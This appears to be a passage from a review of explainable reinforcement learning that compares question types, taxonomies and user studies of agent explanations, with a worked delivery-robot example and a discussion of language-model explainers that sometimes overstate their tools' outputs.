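In more recent work, Huang and colleagues had a robot hand over to an expert when its confidence fell, and it completed more tasks than it did without help. That comparison alone does not show that low confidence was a good signal of when to hand over, since an expert who stepped in at random might also have helped. Participants in the 2022 survey saw pictures or videos of a robot before and after one action and rated its answer. They did not have to make any decisions, so a badly calibrated percentage could have scored as well as an accurate one.

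## Whether the question types are complete and distinct

Most researchers who classify explanations of learned policies sort methods by when the explanation is produced, which part of the system it draws on or what it explains, rather than by the user's question. If these classifications make distinctions that Lim and Dey's eight types lack, the types may be incomplete. The table shows where each classification puts reward decomposition, which splits an action value into a part for each kind of reward.

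| Classification | Sorted by | Place of reward decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Lim and Dey (2010) | The user's question | Why or why not |
| Puiutta and Veith (2020) | Scope and timing | Global, after the fact |
| Dazeley and colleagues (2021) | Position in a chain of causes | Action, as an answer to "why not another?" |
| Milani and colleagues (2022) | Part of the learning problem | Learning process and decision process |
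| Saulières (2026) | Target and manner | A single action, explained by expected rewards |

### Four classifications that start elsewhere

Puiutta and Veith's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* sorts methods into four groups by whether they are local or global and whether they are built-in or after-the-fact. It labels reward decomposition global and after-the-fact. "Global" is odd, because the robot's values at wet/10 explain one choice. "After-the-fact" is right for the version in *TalkToAgent*, which splits the rewards of a finished policy, but wrong for the agents of Juozapaitis and colleagues, which use the components to choose their actions. The survey lists three other methods under both local and global. Puiutta and Veith took their scheme from an earlier one that they describe as neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive.

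Milani and colleagues divide explanation methods into three groups. *Feature importance* covers the features of a state that affected an action. *Learning process and decision process* covers training experiences and parts of the task itself, such as its rewards and how states follow one another. *Policy level* covers long-term behaviour. Putting reward decomposition in the second group makes it clear that the method explains a choice by something outside the state. Only that kind of explanation could distinguish the robot that avoids slips from the one that avoids leaving mud. But the second group also includes methods that trace behaviour to particular moments in training, so a reader who knows only a method's group can't tell whether it shows what the agent was rewarded for or what happened to it while it learned.

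Dazeley and colleagues adapted a psychological model of how people explain behaviour into a framework of seven causally linked parts. What an agent perceives and what others expect of it affect its *disposition*, a temporary internal condition such as having passed a safety threshold. The disposition leads to a goal, the goal to an action and the action to an outcome. Events outside the agent's control, such as a wheel slipping, can also lead to the outcome. In 2021 most research covered only a shorter chain from perception to action to outcome. Reward decomposition belongs to the "action" part of that chain.

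This framework is good at separating the causes of an outcome. If the robot slips at wet/4, its choice of Short and the slip are separate causes of the failed delivery. The framework is less good at showing the purpose of a choice. The shorter chain omits goals because Dazeley and colleagues assume that such an agent has one fixed goal, which users know or can be told. But someone who knows that the robot's goal is to deliver parcels still doesn't know whether it took Long because of slips or because of mud. Dazeley and colleagues also list several questions under each part, including why and why not, so their classification by cause relies on question types for its finer divisions.

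Saulières sorts methods first by what they explain and then by how they explain it. Under this scheme, reward decomposition explains an action by its expected outcomes, in the form of rewards. This is probably the most informative of the four placements. It groups the method with forecasts of future states and separates it from saliency maps and Shapley values, which explain an action by features of the state. But it doesn't show whether the user gets the values for the chosen action alone (a why answer) or a comparison with a foil (a why-not answer).

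The classifications disagree about other methods too. Milani and colleagues put surrogate trees under feature importance, while Saulières puts them at the level of the whole policy because the main product of these methods is a readable policy. EDGE, a 2021 method, learns to predict the final reward of a run and marks the steps that mattered most to that reward. Milani and colleagues group it with reward decomposition, while Saulières groups it with explanations of sequences. All these placements are defensible because one method can have several uses.

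Lim and Dey's question types don't specify what a question is about (its target), but Saulières's scheme does. "Why?" can be about an action, a run, its outcome or the whole policy, and each needs a different answer. This is a reason to keep the question types and add a second label to every question for its target.

### Questions the eight types leave out

A question missing from the list needs a new type only if no existing type would cover it when applied to another target. By this test, "when" does not need one, although it has several meanings. "When does the robot take Short?" is a request for the conditions that produce an action, which Lim and Dey call a how-to question. "When will the parcel arrive?" is a what question about an outcome instead of an action. At wet/10 the answer is after 6 steps, and the explainer needs an environment model or a record of past runs to give it. "When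 did it go wrong?" is a why question about an outcome, and its answer is a moment. EDGE can answer it for a lost game of Pong by marking the steps that contributed most to the loss.

"What else" doesn't need its own type either, because giving similar past cases is one way to answer a why question. If the user means "What else could the robot have done?", the list of outputs answers the question.

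Questions about training are different. Suppose the robot has made three training runs from wet/10: one with Long, then two with Short, the first of which ended in a delivery and the second in a slip. If its estimates start at 0 and the step size is 0.1, they are now 0.4 for Long and −2.48 for Short, so it prefers Long. We can find out which run was responsible by removing each of the Short runs in turn:

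| Runs with Short | Estimate for Short | Estimate for Long | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, then slip | −2.48 | 0.4 | Long |
| Slip only | −3.2 | 0.4 | Long |
| Delivery only | 0.8 | 0.4 | Short |

The slip is the experience that made the robot prefer Long. Milani and colleagues describe a 2020 method that looks for such experiences by identifying recorded transitions whose removal would greatly change the estimated action values. The method also helps users judge whether there was enough data and what kind was missing. Milani and colleagues caution that knowing which experiences shaped a decision does not show how to change the training to prevent that decision.

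None of the eight types covers how training produced a behaviour. A why answer takes the policy as given and explains how it got from a state to an action. Two robots could arrive at identical policies, with the same network parameters, through different training runs. All eight answers would then be the same for both robots, but the answer about training would differ. A list for learned policies therefore needs a type for the origin of a behaviour. Liao and colleagues' question bank comes close with its category for training data. The type is especially useful for explaining mistakes. For example, when the robot with safer wheels still takes Long, the explanation is that it trained with the old wheels.

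"Was the robot right to take Long?" combines two questions. The first is whether Long was the best action according to the robot's own rewards. Anyone with an accurate model of the environment can answer that by comparing what would follow from each action, so the what-if type covers it. The second is whether the rewards themselves are right, for instance whether the penalty for a slip should be 30.

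Dazeley and colleagues discuss expectations that an agent might have to meet besides its main task, including laws, business rules and unwritten customs, such as keeping out of a doctor's way in an emergency ward. They want agents to explain which expectation they followed, why they selected it and how it changed their behaviour. That would be a valuable kind of why explanation, but it would not settle whether the agent followed the right rule. People need a standard from outside the policy to judge that. It seems better to treat this judgement as evaluation, using explanations as evidence, than to add "right or wrong" as a ninth type, because no explainer could produce it by itself.

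Some gaps probably exist because researchers have concentrated on a few questions. Emamirad, Omran and colleagues (2023), in *A System's Approach Taxonomy for User-Centred XAI*, judge that most types of explanation in the literature answer only "how" and "why". In Saulières's survey, 176 works explain whole policies and 90 explain actions, but only 13 explain sequences. A list of questions compiled from existing methods is likely to miss questions that no method addresses yet.

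### Where the types overlap

Two types are not distinct if every correct answer to a question of one type also answers the matching question of the other. Why-not and how-to questions come closest to this; for example, "Short requires a dry floor or a charge below 6" can answer both.

The sources also blur the line between contrastive and counterfactual questions. Saulières presents counterfactual states as an answer to why an agent took one action rather than another. The survey describes algorithmic recourse, a related field, as answering the same kind of question and also recommending how to get the other result. Dazeley and colleagues change what the two terms mean partway through their paper. In their lists of questions, "contrastive" means why not, and "counterfactual" means which change would produce another action. In their discussion, "contrastive" means which change would bring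 about a particular outcome, and "counterfactual" means what would happen in other circumstances. They regard the two as different views of the same predictive mechanism.

Two questions can share a mechanism and still be different. There is a reason to keep both types as long as some good answers to one question, such as action values, don't answer the other.

A plain why question can also contain a why-not question, because the asker often has an unspoken foil in mind. When there are more than two actions, the right answer depends on the foil. Suppose again that the robot can wait for the floor to dry, which takes as long as 6 steps, and then take Short. At wet/10 this is worth 2, compared with 4 for Long. Long is better than taking Short immediately because it avoids slips, but it is better than waiting only because it takes 6 steps instead of 8. "It took Long to avoid a slip" would therefore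 be the wrong answer for someone who wondered why the robot didn't wait.

Keeping both question types is more practical than dropping the why type and asking every user for a foil, because some users have none. A foil is worth asking for when the possible alternatives would lead to different answers.

What-if questions overlap with why questions in another way, because people often ask what-if questions to answer why questions. Someone who learns that the robot at wet/10 would take Short on a dry floor has learned that the wet floor was necessary for its choice of Long. AXIS, the program that queries a driving simulator, systematically runs several what-if experiments to answer a single why question. A user may want to see only the resulting why answer, without the what-if answers that support it.

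The robot with safer wheels shows that what-if and why-not questions differ even when they name the same alternative. The complete answer to "What would happen if it took Short at wet/10?" is that it would deliver the parcel 95 per cent of the time, with an expected return of 6. That doesn't answer "Why didn't it take Short?" and makes the choice more puzzling, because the expected return of Long is only 4.

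The eight types sort questions rather than answers, which is a good reply to the objection that two types sometimes have the same answer. For example, "The robot took the longer route" can answer two different questions, "What did it do?" and "Why is my parcel late?" The types still differ in what the asker supplies and what the asker wants to find out.

Lim and Dey can't fully rely on this defence, because they present their list as types of explanation, and their division between model-independent and model-dependent types is about answers. That division is least clear for why-not, how-to and certainty questions, each of which has more than one kind of answer. Someone also still has to work out which question a person meant. The builder of an explanation tool therefore needs to record both the question and the kind of answer it calls for, such as conditions on the state, expected rewards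 or simulated consequences.

### Sorting questions automatically

If people's questions were hopelessly ambiguous, a program would find it hard to match them to the right method. *TalkToAgent* (2025) is a partial test of this. It uses language models to explain a policy that controls two pumps feeding four connected tanks. The policy's task is to keep the water in the two lower tanks at set levels. A user types a question, and a language model called the *coordinator* chooses one of five tools:

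- **Feature importance** estimates how much each part of the state influenced the action.
- **Expected outcomes** simulates the policy and splits the predicted rewards by kind and by time.
- **Counterfactual actions** simulates other pump settings over a period that the user chooses.
- **Counterfactual behaviour** alters the policy's actions to match a description, such as "more conservative" or "opposite".
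- **Counterfactual policies** writes and simulates a different control rule that the user describes, such as switching a pump between two settings.

The researchers wrote 90 test questions, 20 for each of the first four tools and 10 for the last, and ran the test ten times. They report an accuracy of 96.7 per cent with GPT-4.1 as the coordinator. Their detailed results list 97.5 per cent when the model saw descriptions of the tools and a few labelled examples, and 96.6 per cent when it saw only the descriptions. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 88.7 per cent with the examples and 85.0 per cent without them. GPT-4.1 also extracted the details the tools needed, such as times and pump settings, without error.

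Most of the wrong choices involved questions about counterfactual behaviour. One example was a request to "keep the same action", which the tool for counterfactual actions could also have handled. Some errors were therefore harmless and occurred because two tools could do the same job. The test counted only one tool as correct for each question, so it could not measure how often more than one was suitable.

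These results show that a language model can reliably route clearly written questions to a small set of tools. They are much weaker evidence about Lim and Dey's types, because the five categories do not match question types. Feature importance and expected outcomes both answer why questions. The counterfactual tools handle both "What if we set the voltage of pump 1 to 2.5?" and "Why don't we use an on-off controller instead?", so the coordinator never had to distinguish a what-if question from a why-not question. It could therefore score well even if people often confuse the two.

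The test cannot show that the list is complete either, since the researchers wrote every question with one of the five tools in mind. The list had no category for how-to questions or for certainty, and they left explanations of the whole policy for later work. They propose a future version in which the user names a desired outcome and the program looks for actions or policies that would achieve it, which would answer how-to questions about outcomes. A stronger test would take questions from people who had never seen the list, let several judges assign more than one type to each question, and measure how often the judges agreed.

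### Fluent answers that go beyond the tool's output

Choosing the right tool does not guarantee a right answer. In *TalkToAgent*, a second language model turns the tool's charts into a written explanation and can add claims that the charts do not support. In one example, a user asked what the agent was trying to achieve. The program answered that the agent was giving priority to the second tank, citing a forecast of rewards that showed a large penalty for that tank's water level and then a rapid improvement. But the tank furthest from its target will have the largest penalty and the most room to improve whatever the agent's priorities are, so the forecast is not evidence of what the agent was trying to achieve.

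An answer can also follow the tool's output and still be wrong, if the output is wrong. After the language model had written an explanation, the researchers found an error in the code that had calculated each feature's influence. Correcting it changed the figures only slightly and left the main conclusion intact, but a larger error could have produced an equally fluent explanation.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, measured how inaccurate such explanations can be. They simulated a rescue team in which some agents explored every room before helping anyone, while others cleared rubble and rescued victims as soon as they found them. They gave GPT-4 a record of an agent's states and actions, and asked it to explain moves that both kinds of agent would have made. It identified the exploring agents' strategy in none of 20 cases,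 because it treated their moves as attempts to rescue someone.

When GPT-4 instead received the path through a surrogate decision tree, it identified the strategy in 18 of the 20 cases, but it still named the agent's immediate goal correctly in only 7. A newer model might make better use of the record of moves, but no model can identify the agent's strategy from a record that fits both strategies.

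Zhang and colleagues also asked 29 people to mark false information or faulty reasoning in explanations of these agents. Whether participants marked an explanation was not significantly related to whether it contained invented information. The participants were not told which strategy the agent was following, so they had little to check the explanations against. *TalkToAgent* shows users the charts alongside the text, so a careful reader can at least notice when the two disagree.

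## Which questions people ask and which answers help them

Researchers wrote the test questions for *TalkToAgent*, but *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (Lim and Dey, 2009) collected questions from potential users. Its two surveys suggest very different levels of demand for each type of explanation.

### Questions people think of and answers they accept

In the first survey, 250 people considered scenarios about context-aware applications and said what they would want to know, without being prompted with types of explanation. Of these, 19.0 per cent wanted to know why the application had acted as it did, 13.4 per cent asked a how question and 8.2 per cent asked why it had not done something else. Only 1.7 per cent wanted to know how certain it was, and 0.5 per cent asked a what-if question. In the second survey, Lim and Dey asked 610 other people to rate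 a type of explanation they were offered. Every type scored above the midpoint of the scale, including those that hardly anyone had requested in the first survey.

People learn from a prompt that an answer is available. Someone waiting for a parcel may not think to ask what the robot would do on a dry floor, but may like the idea once somebody suggests it. People in the first survey also had to come up with a question and probably mentioned whatever bothered them most, while those in the second could welcome an explanation without giving up anything for it. Answers to what-if questions may therefore be useful even though few people asked such questions, and people may not take the trouble to read the explanations they rated highly. The first survey is probably the better guide to what an explanation tool should show by default, and the second to what it should keep available on request.

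### Which answers improved understanding

Unlike the two surveys, *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, also 2009) tested whether the answers help. In its experiment, 158 people saw examples of a system's decisions with one type of explanation or none, then answered questions that tested their understanding of the system. Those who had seen why explanations got 80.0 per cent right, compared with 74.2 per cent for why-not explanations and 61.7 per cent for no explanation. Those who had seen what-if explanations did no better than those who had seen none.

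Lim, Dey and Avrahami found that why-not answers take more mental effort than why answers. The robot example suggests that this may be because readers have to restate "The floor was not dry and the charge was not below 6" in positive terms to work out what the robot does, whereas they can use "the floor was wet and the charge was enough for Long" directly.

A what-if answer contains less information than either. It adds one more example to those the person has already seen and leaves them to work out the rule. Its value also depends on which inputs they ask about. Someone who has seen the robot take Long at wet/10 and asks about dry/4 learns that it would take Short there, but not whether the floor or the charge made the difference.

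The experiment used a decision tree with three inputs, which favours why explanations because paths through such a small tree are short and each answer reveals a large part of the rule. The answers were also exact, because they came from the tree itself. For a neural network, what-if answers about the policy's action are still exact, but why answers often aren't. The tree also had no later rewards to explain. The experiment is good evidence that a short, true rule teaches people more than isolated cases do, but many policies have no short rule.

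### Questions about a game in progress

Two studies of a much longer task found little interest in "why" questions. *How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017) analysed the commentary on ten professional games of StarCraft II. The players were human, but the researchers wanted a model for software that explains agents, and they chose commentators because their job is to answer questions that the audience cannot ask. The study sorted 1,024 explanations by the question each one answered, using a modified version of Lim and Dey's list.

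In a companion study, *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017), Penney, Dodge and colleagues had ten pairs of students watch a recorded match and try to make sense of it together. They falsely told the students that one player was an AI program, and counted the questions the students asked aloud.

| Type | Commentators' explanations | Viewers' questions |
|---|---|---|
| What | 595 (58%) | 148 (73%) |
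| What could happen | 376 (37%) | 16 (8%) |
| How to | 233 (23%) | 9 (4%) |
| How good or bad an action was | 112 (11%) | 8 (4%) |
| Why | 27 (3%) | 14 (7%) |
| Why not | 6 (1%) | 7 (3%) |

One explanation could answer several questions, so the commentators' percentages add up to more than 100. The categories are also broad. "What" includes any statement about the state of the game, and "what could happen" includes ordinary forecasts as well as imagined cases. Two of the ten pairs asked 140 of the 202 questions, but the proportions are nearly the same without them. Among the other eight pairs, 73 per cent of questions were "what" questions and 8 per cent were "why" or "why not" questions.

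Dodge and colleagues offer two explanations for the clash with the surveys. One is that the audience knew the game well and rarely saw anything that needed a reason. The other is that commentators lack time, because they talk while the game continues and a "why" answer has to connect an earlier event with a later one. They often gave quicker answers, such as a general rule. One said that four enemy units across the map force a player to produce more fighters, and therefore fewer workers. This counts as a "how-to" answer, though it implies why the player was not making workers.

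The viewers' behaviour fits the first explanation better. They could pause and rewind, and one pair spent 61 minutes on a 16-minute recording. Yet only about 10 per cent of all questions were why or why-not questions, and about half of these came after something unexpected happened or something expected did not. Two pairs who never asked why said that the player was doing standard things. Lim and Dey had also found that people want reasons more when a system behaves unexpectedly.

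Viewers of a long match also need many facts before they can ask for reasons. Penney and colleagues counted 21 questions about what the players were building or what was in their armies, and 15 about past events. A written scenario supplies such facts in advance. Some "what" questions were probably also requests for reasons. A viewer who sees troops moving oddly and asks, "Wow, what is happening?" is unlikely to be satisfied with a description of the movement.

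The results clash partly because Dodge and colleagues compare 19 per cent of *people* in the survey with 3 per cent of *explanations* in the commentary. Someone who asks twenty what questions and one why question still wants to know why. Five of the ten pairs of viewers asked at least one why or why-not question, which is a larger share than in the survey, although a whole match gave them more occasions to ask. The results are compatible if most people occasionally want a reason but need facts much more often. The delivery robot makes one choice per run, so questions about it would probably resemble those in the survey, while questions about a robot that worked all day would be more like those in the match.

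### Questions for household robots

A more recent study, *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025), showed 100 people short videos of robots doing housework and written reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. The participants wrote 1,893 questions and rated how important it was that a robot could answer each one. Although the instructions asked for questions that would make the robot explain itself, the largest categories were details of how it carried out the task (21.4 per cent), what it was capable of (12.6 per cent) and how well it had done (10.7 per cent).

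The questions people asked most often differed from the ones they rated most important. They gave the highest ratings to questions about what a robot would do in difficult hypothetical situations and how it made sure its actions were correct. "Why" questions had the second-lowest average rating of the 12 categories. This helps explain the two surveys from 2009, in which what-if questions were rare but people rated the answers well. A person may ask only once what the robot would do if its battery failed on the stairs, but care more about that answer than about why the robot took today's route.

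The low rating for why questions may partly reflect the material. The videos came from public demonstrations, and only a few of the written reports described failures, such as a broken plate, so little in them would make people want to know why. People also rated only their own questions, so each category's average comes only from those who asked a question in that category.

Wachowiak and colleagues also found that people who called themselves novices in robotics asked more about simple facts, such as what the robot had done, while experienced users asked more about difficult situations and how the robot made decisions. A list of questions that suits a robot's engineers may therefore not reflect what its owners ask.

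### Two answers to the same why question

Few studies of learned policies compare answers to different questions. Boggess and colleagues, for example, tested their answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions about teams of agents, but compared them with a baseline method's answers rather than with each other. Users did better with the new answers, but this does not show which question is most worth answering.

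*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared saliency maps with reward bars, which split the value of each action into its components, as ways of explaining why an agent acted. The researchers built a simple strategy game in which the agent had to attack one of four objects at each turn. The 124 participants, none of whom had taken a course in AI, predicted the agent's choice at 14 points and then saw what it did. One group saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. At the end, all participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

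Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation did significantly better than the group that saw neither. The reward bars, unlike the maps, showed that the agent's values included penalties for attacking its own side, which it had sometimes done when acting at random during training. The finished policy never seemed to do this unless it had no other option. Eight participants noticed these misplaced penalties, and all eight had seen reward bars. The evidence for a special benefit from saliency maps is weaker. Of the 15 participants who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, ten had seen the maps, but so had about half of all participants.

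No group got better at predicting the agent's choices with practice. At three of the 14 points, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. People with both tried to take everything into account, while those with neither could use a simple rule, such as "the agent attacks the weakest enemy". The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. But simple rules failed when the agent chose a target that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, and no group did better than guessing in those cases.

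Anderson and colleagues conclude that people need different explanations in different situations. That seems right, but the participants' descriptions may overstate how much they learned. Participants earned credit for saying that the agent maximises its score, and the reward bars display predicted scores, so some may have repeated what was on the screen without being able to use it.

Later results also suggest that adding explanations can have drawbacks. The combination of video and reward bars in the COViz study, for example, worked best but was unpopular. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) examines agents that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions instead of a learned policy. In some scenarios, people who had received no explanation were more confident that the system behaved correctly than people who had received full ones. The explanations may have been faulty,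 or the extra detail may have given people good reasons for doubt. Explanations that named a foil stayed about the same length even when the full explanations grew longer, so they may help avoid overload if the foil is the one the user has in mind.

### Measuring what people can do

Many studies ask people how well they understood an explanation or how satisfied they were with it. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should also measure *actionability*, an explanation's ability to affect what people do. They propose tasks in which people debug an agent or work alongside one. The table applies some of these tasks to the delivery robot.

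| Task | With the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Say which route it will take at wet/4. |
| Identify the goal | Decide whether it avoids slips or muddy tracks. |
| Change the action | Say what would make it take Short at wet/10. |
| Complete a task together | Help it to deliver more parcels. |
| Avoid conflict | Stay off the route that it is about to take. |

They also suggest measuring how long people take, though this is a noisy measure.

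These tasks favour different types of explanation. A person who knows the robot's rule can predict its route at wet/4 without knowing anything about slips, but needs to know about the rewards to identify its goal. A ranking based on one task therefore can't show which type is best in general. The tasks also exclude some explanations that users might need in practice. For example, if the test is to find a change that makes the robot take Short, the explanation can't mention dry/10, because that would give away the answer.

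Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that gets no explanation, because people can often guess an agent's behaviour without one. They would also keep the questions about confidence and satisfaction. The answers can show whether people would want to use an explanation, and comparing them with performance shows whether the explanation makes people confident in false beliefs.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of explanation in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each rewarded for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, staying alive, or losing a life as quickly as possible. One hundred people saw moments from the games with an explanation of the agent's decision, then chose which of the four goals the agent had. Each person used all four kinds of explanation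 and rated from 1 to 5 how well each had helped them understand the goal.

| Explanation | Goals identified | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent from a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards for each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The reward forecasts did better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing, mainly because of one goal. The agent that tried to lose a life was the only one with negative rewards, and people identified it 50.5 per cent of the time. For the other three goals, the average was about 30 per cent.

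When people saw saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and networks rely on different parts of the screen for a given goal. A saliency map also leaves out the rewards, so people could not use it to tell the robot that avoids slips from the one that avoids muddy tracks.

The ratings were a poor guide to performance. People felt they understood the sentence about the next action almost as well as the video, but they identified only about half as many goals with the sentence. When they were very confident in an answer based on the sentence, they were right 20.8 per cent of the time. The reward forecasts ranked second for accuracy but last for how well people felt they understood them. Judged by ratings alone, the sentence would have seemed better than the forecasts.

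The length of time an explanation covers seems to matter more than whether it answers a "what" or a "why" question. The video and the sentence about the next action both answer "what" questions, but participants did little better than guessing with the sentence. The video covers a stretch of time, over which an agent's goal becomes visible. The study can't separate the effect of covering more time from the effect of using video instead of text or a still image. Several participants also said that the task or the explanations confused them, so clearer instructions might have changed the results.

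People seem to look for goals when they try to understand a policy. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), learners explained a robot's behaviour in their own words. Many mentioned features of the environment, their costs and the trade-offs between them, as if trying to infer the reward function. Those who reasoned this way also learned the policies better. The study grouped learners by the explanations they gave instead of assigning them a type of explanation to use, so better learners may simply notice the trade-offs.

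This habit could also affect which what-if answers people find satisfying. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) contrasts two such answers about a car that stops for pedestrians. One gives the cause (the car would not have stopped if they had not been there), and the other gives the reason (it would have hit them if it had not stopped). The paper predicts that people who think of the car as an agent may be dissatisfied with only the cause. For the robot, "On a dry floor it would have taken Short" gives the cause, and "If it had taken Short, it might have slipped" gives the reason. A test that treated both as what-if answers could miss the difference.

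### Choosing explanations by the user's goal

Lim and colleagues proposed in 2019 that designers should choose types of explanation by what the user wants to achieve. They distinguish three goals:

- **Find the causes of a result.** Users can look for odd values among the inputs, read a why answer or compare the result with a foil.
- **Learn how the system generally behaves.** Certainty answers show how likely a result is, and examples show typical cases and near misses. Lim and colleagues call the examples "when" explanations.
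- **Predict and control the system.** Users can read the conditions for a result in a how-to answer, or test a particular case with a what-if question.

The proposal draws on theories of reasoning from philosophy and psychology. It is a position paper, so it does not test whether people do better with the recommended types of explanation. It also reports that Lim and Dey's later studies found people often used different types for the same task, which is evidence against applying the scheme strictly.

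Some of the experimental evidence is consistent with what Lim and colleagues wrote. They knew of no explanation based on feature influence that specifically helped people predict and control a system, and in Anderson's study, the participants who saw saliency maps did not become better at predicting what the agent would do. Lim and colleagues also recommend examples for learning how a system behaves in general, and in the Ms. Pac-Man study, the most useful explanation was a video of a similar case.

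The experiment with the decision tree fits the proposal less well. The proposal recommends "what-if" explanations for prediction and "why" explanations for finding causes, but in the experiment "why" explanations improved understanding most and "what-if" explanations did not help. This makes sense for a system with a short rule, because someone who learns the rule as the cause of one decision can use it to predict the next.

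Explanations that give no causes can also help people find an agent's faults. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users request clips of an agent by choosing how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. The program translates the request into a formula about the order of events and searches recordings for matches. For example, someone who notices the frog in the game Frogger hopping backwards for no apparent reason can ask for clips where it does so even though the road ahead is clear.

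Each clip answers only a "what" question, but users can request a series of clips to test an idea about why the agent acts as it does. In a debugging task, people with some knowledge of AI did better with this program than with a fixed summary of the agent's behaviour. Amitai and colleagues also saw these people form ideas about the agent and then confirm or reject them. The benefit probably came from being able to choose the next question, which would be missed by matching each goal to a fixed type of explanation.

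A proper test of the proposal would give people with different goals each type of explanation, and none of these studies did that. The evidence so far supports starting from the user's task and checking whether people can do it with the explanation, but not assigning one type to each goal. The content of an answer can matter as much as its type, as shown by the reward bars and saliency maps, which answered the same why question.

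Because the robot's rule is short, several types of explanation can serve the same goal. A cleaner who wants the robot to take Short at wet/10 could read the rule, ask what the robot would do on a dry floor, or ask how to change its route. Any of these could lead the cleaner to mop the floor. If the policy were a large network with no short rule, the cleaner could still ask the what-if question, but would have to think of a dry floor first. A how-to search could suggest the dry floor.
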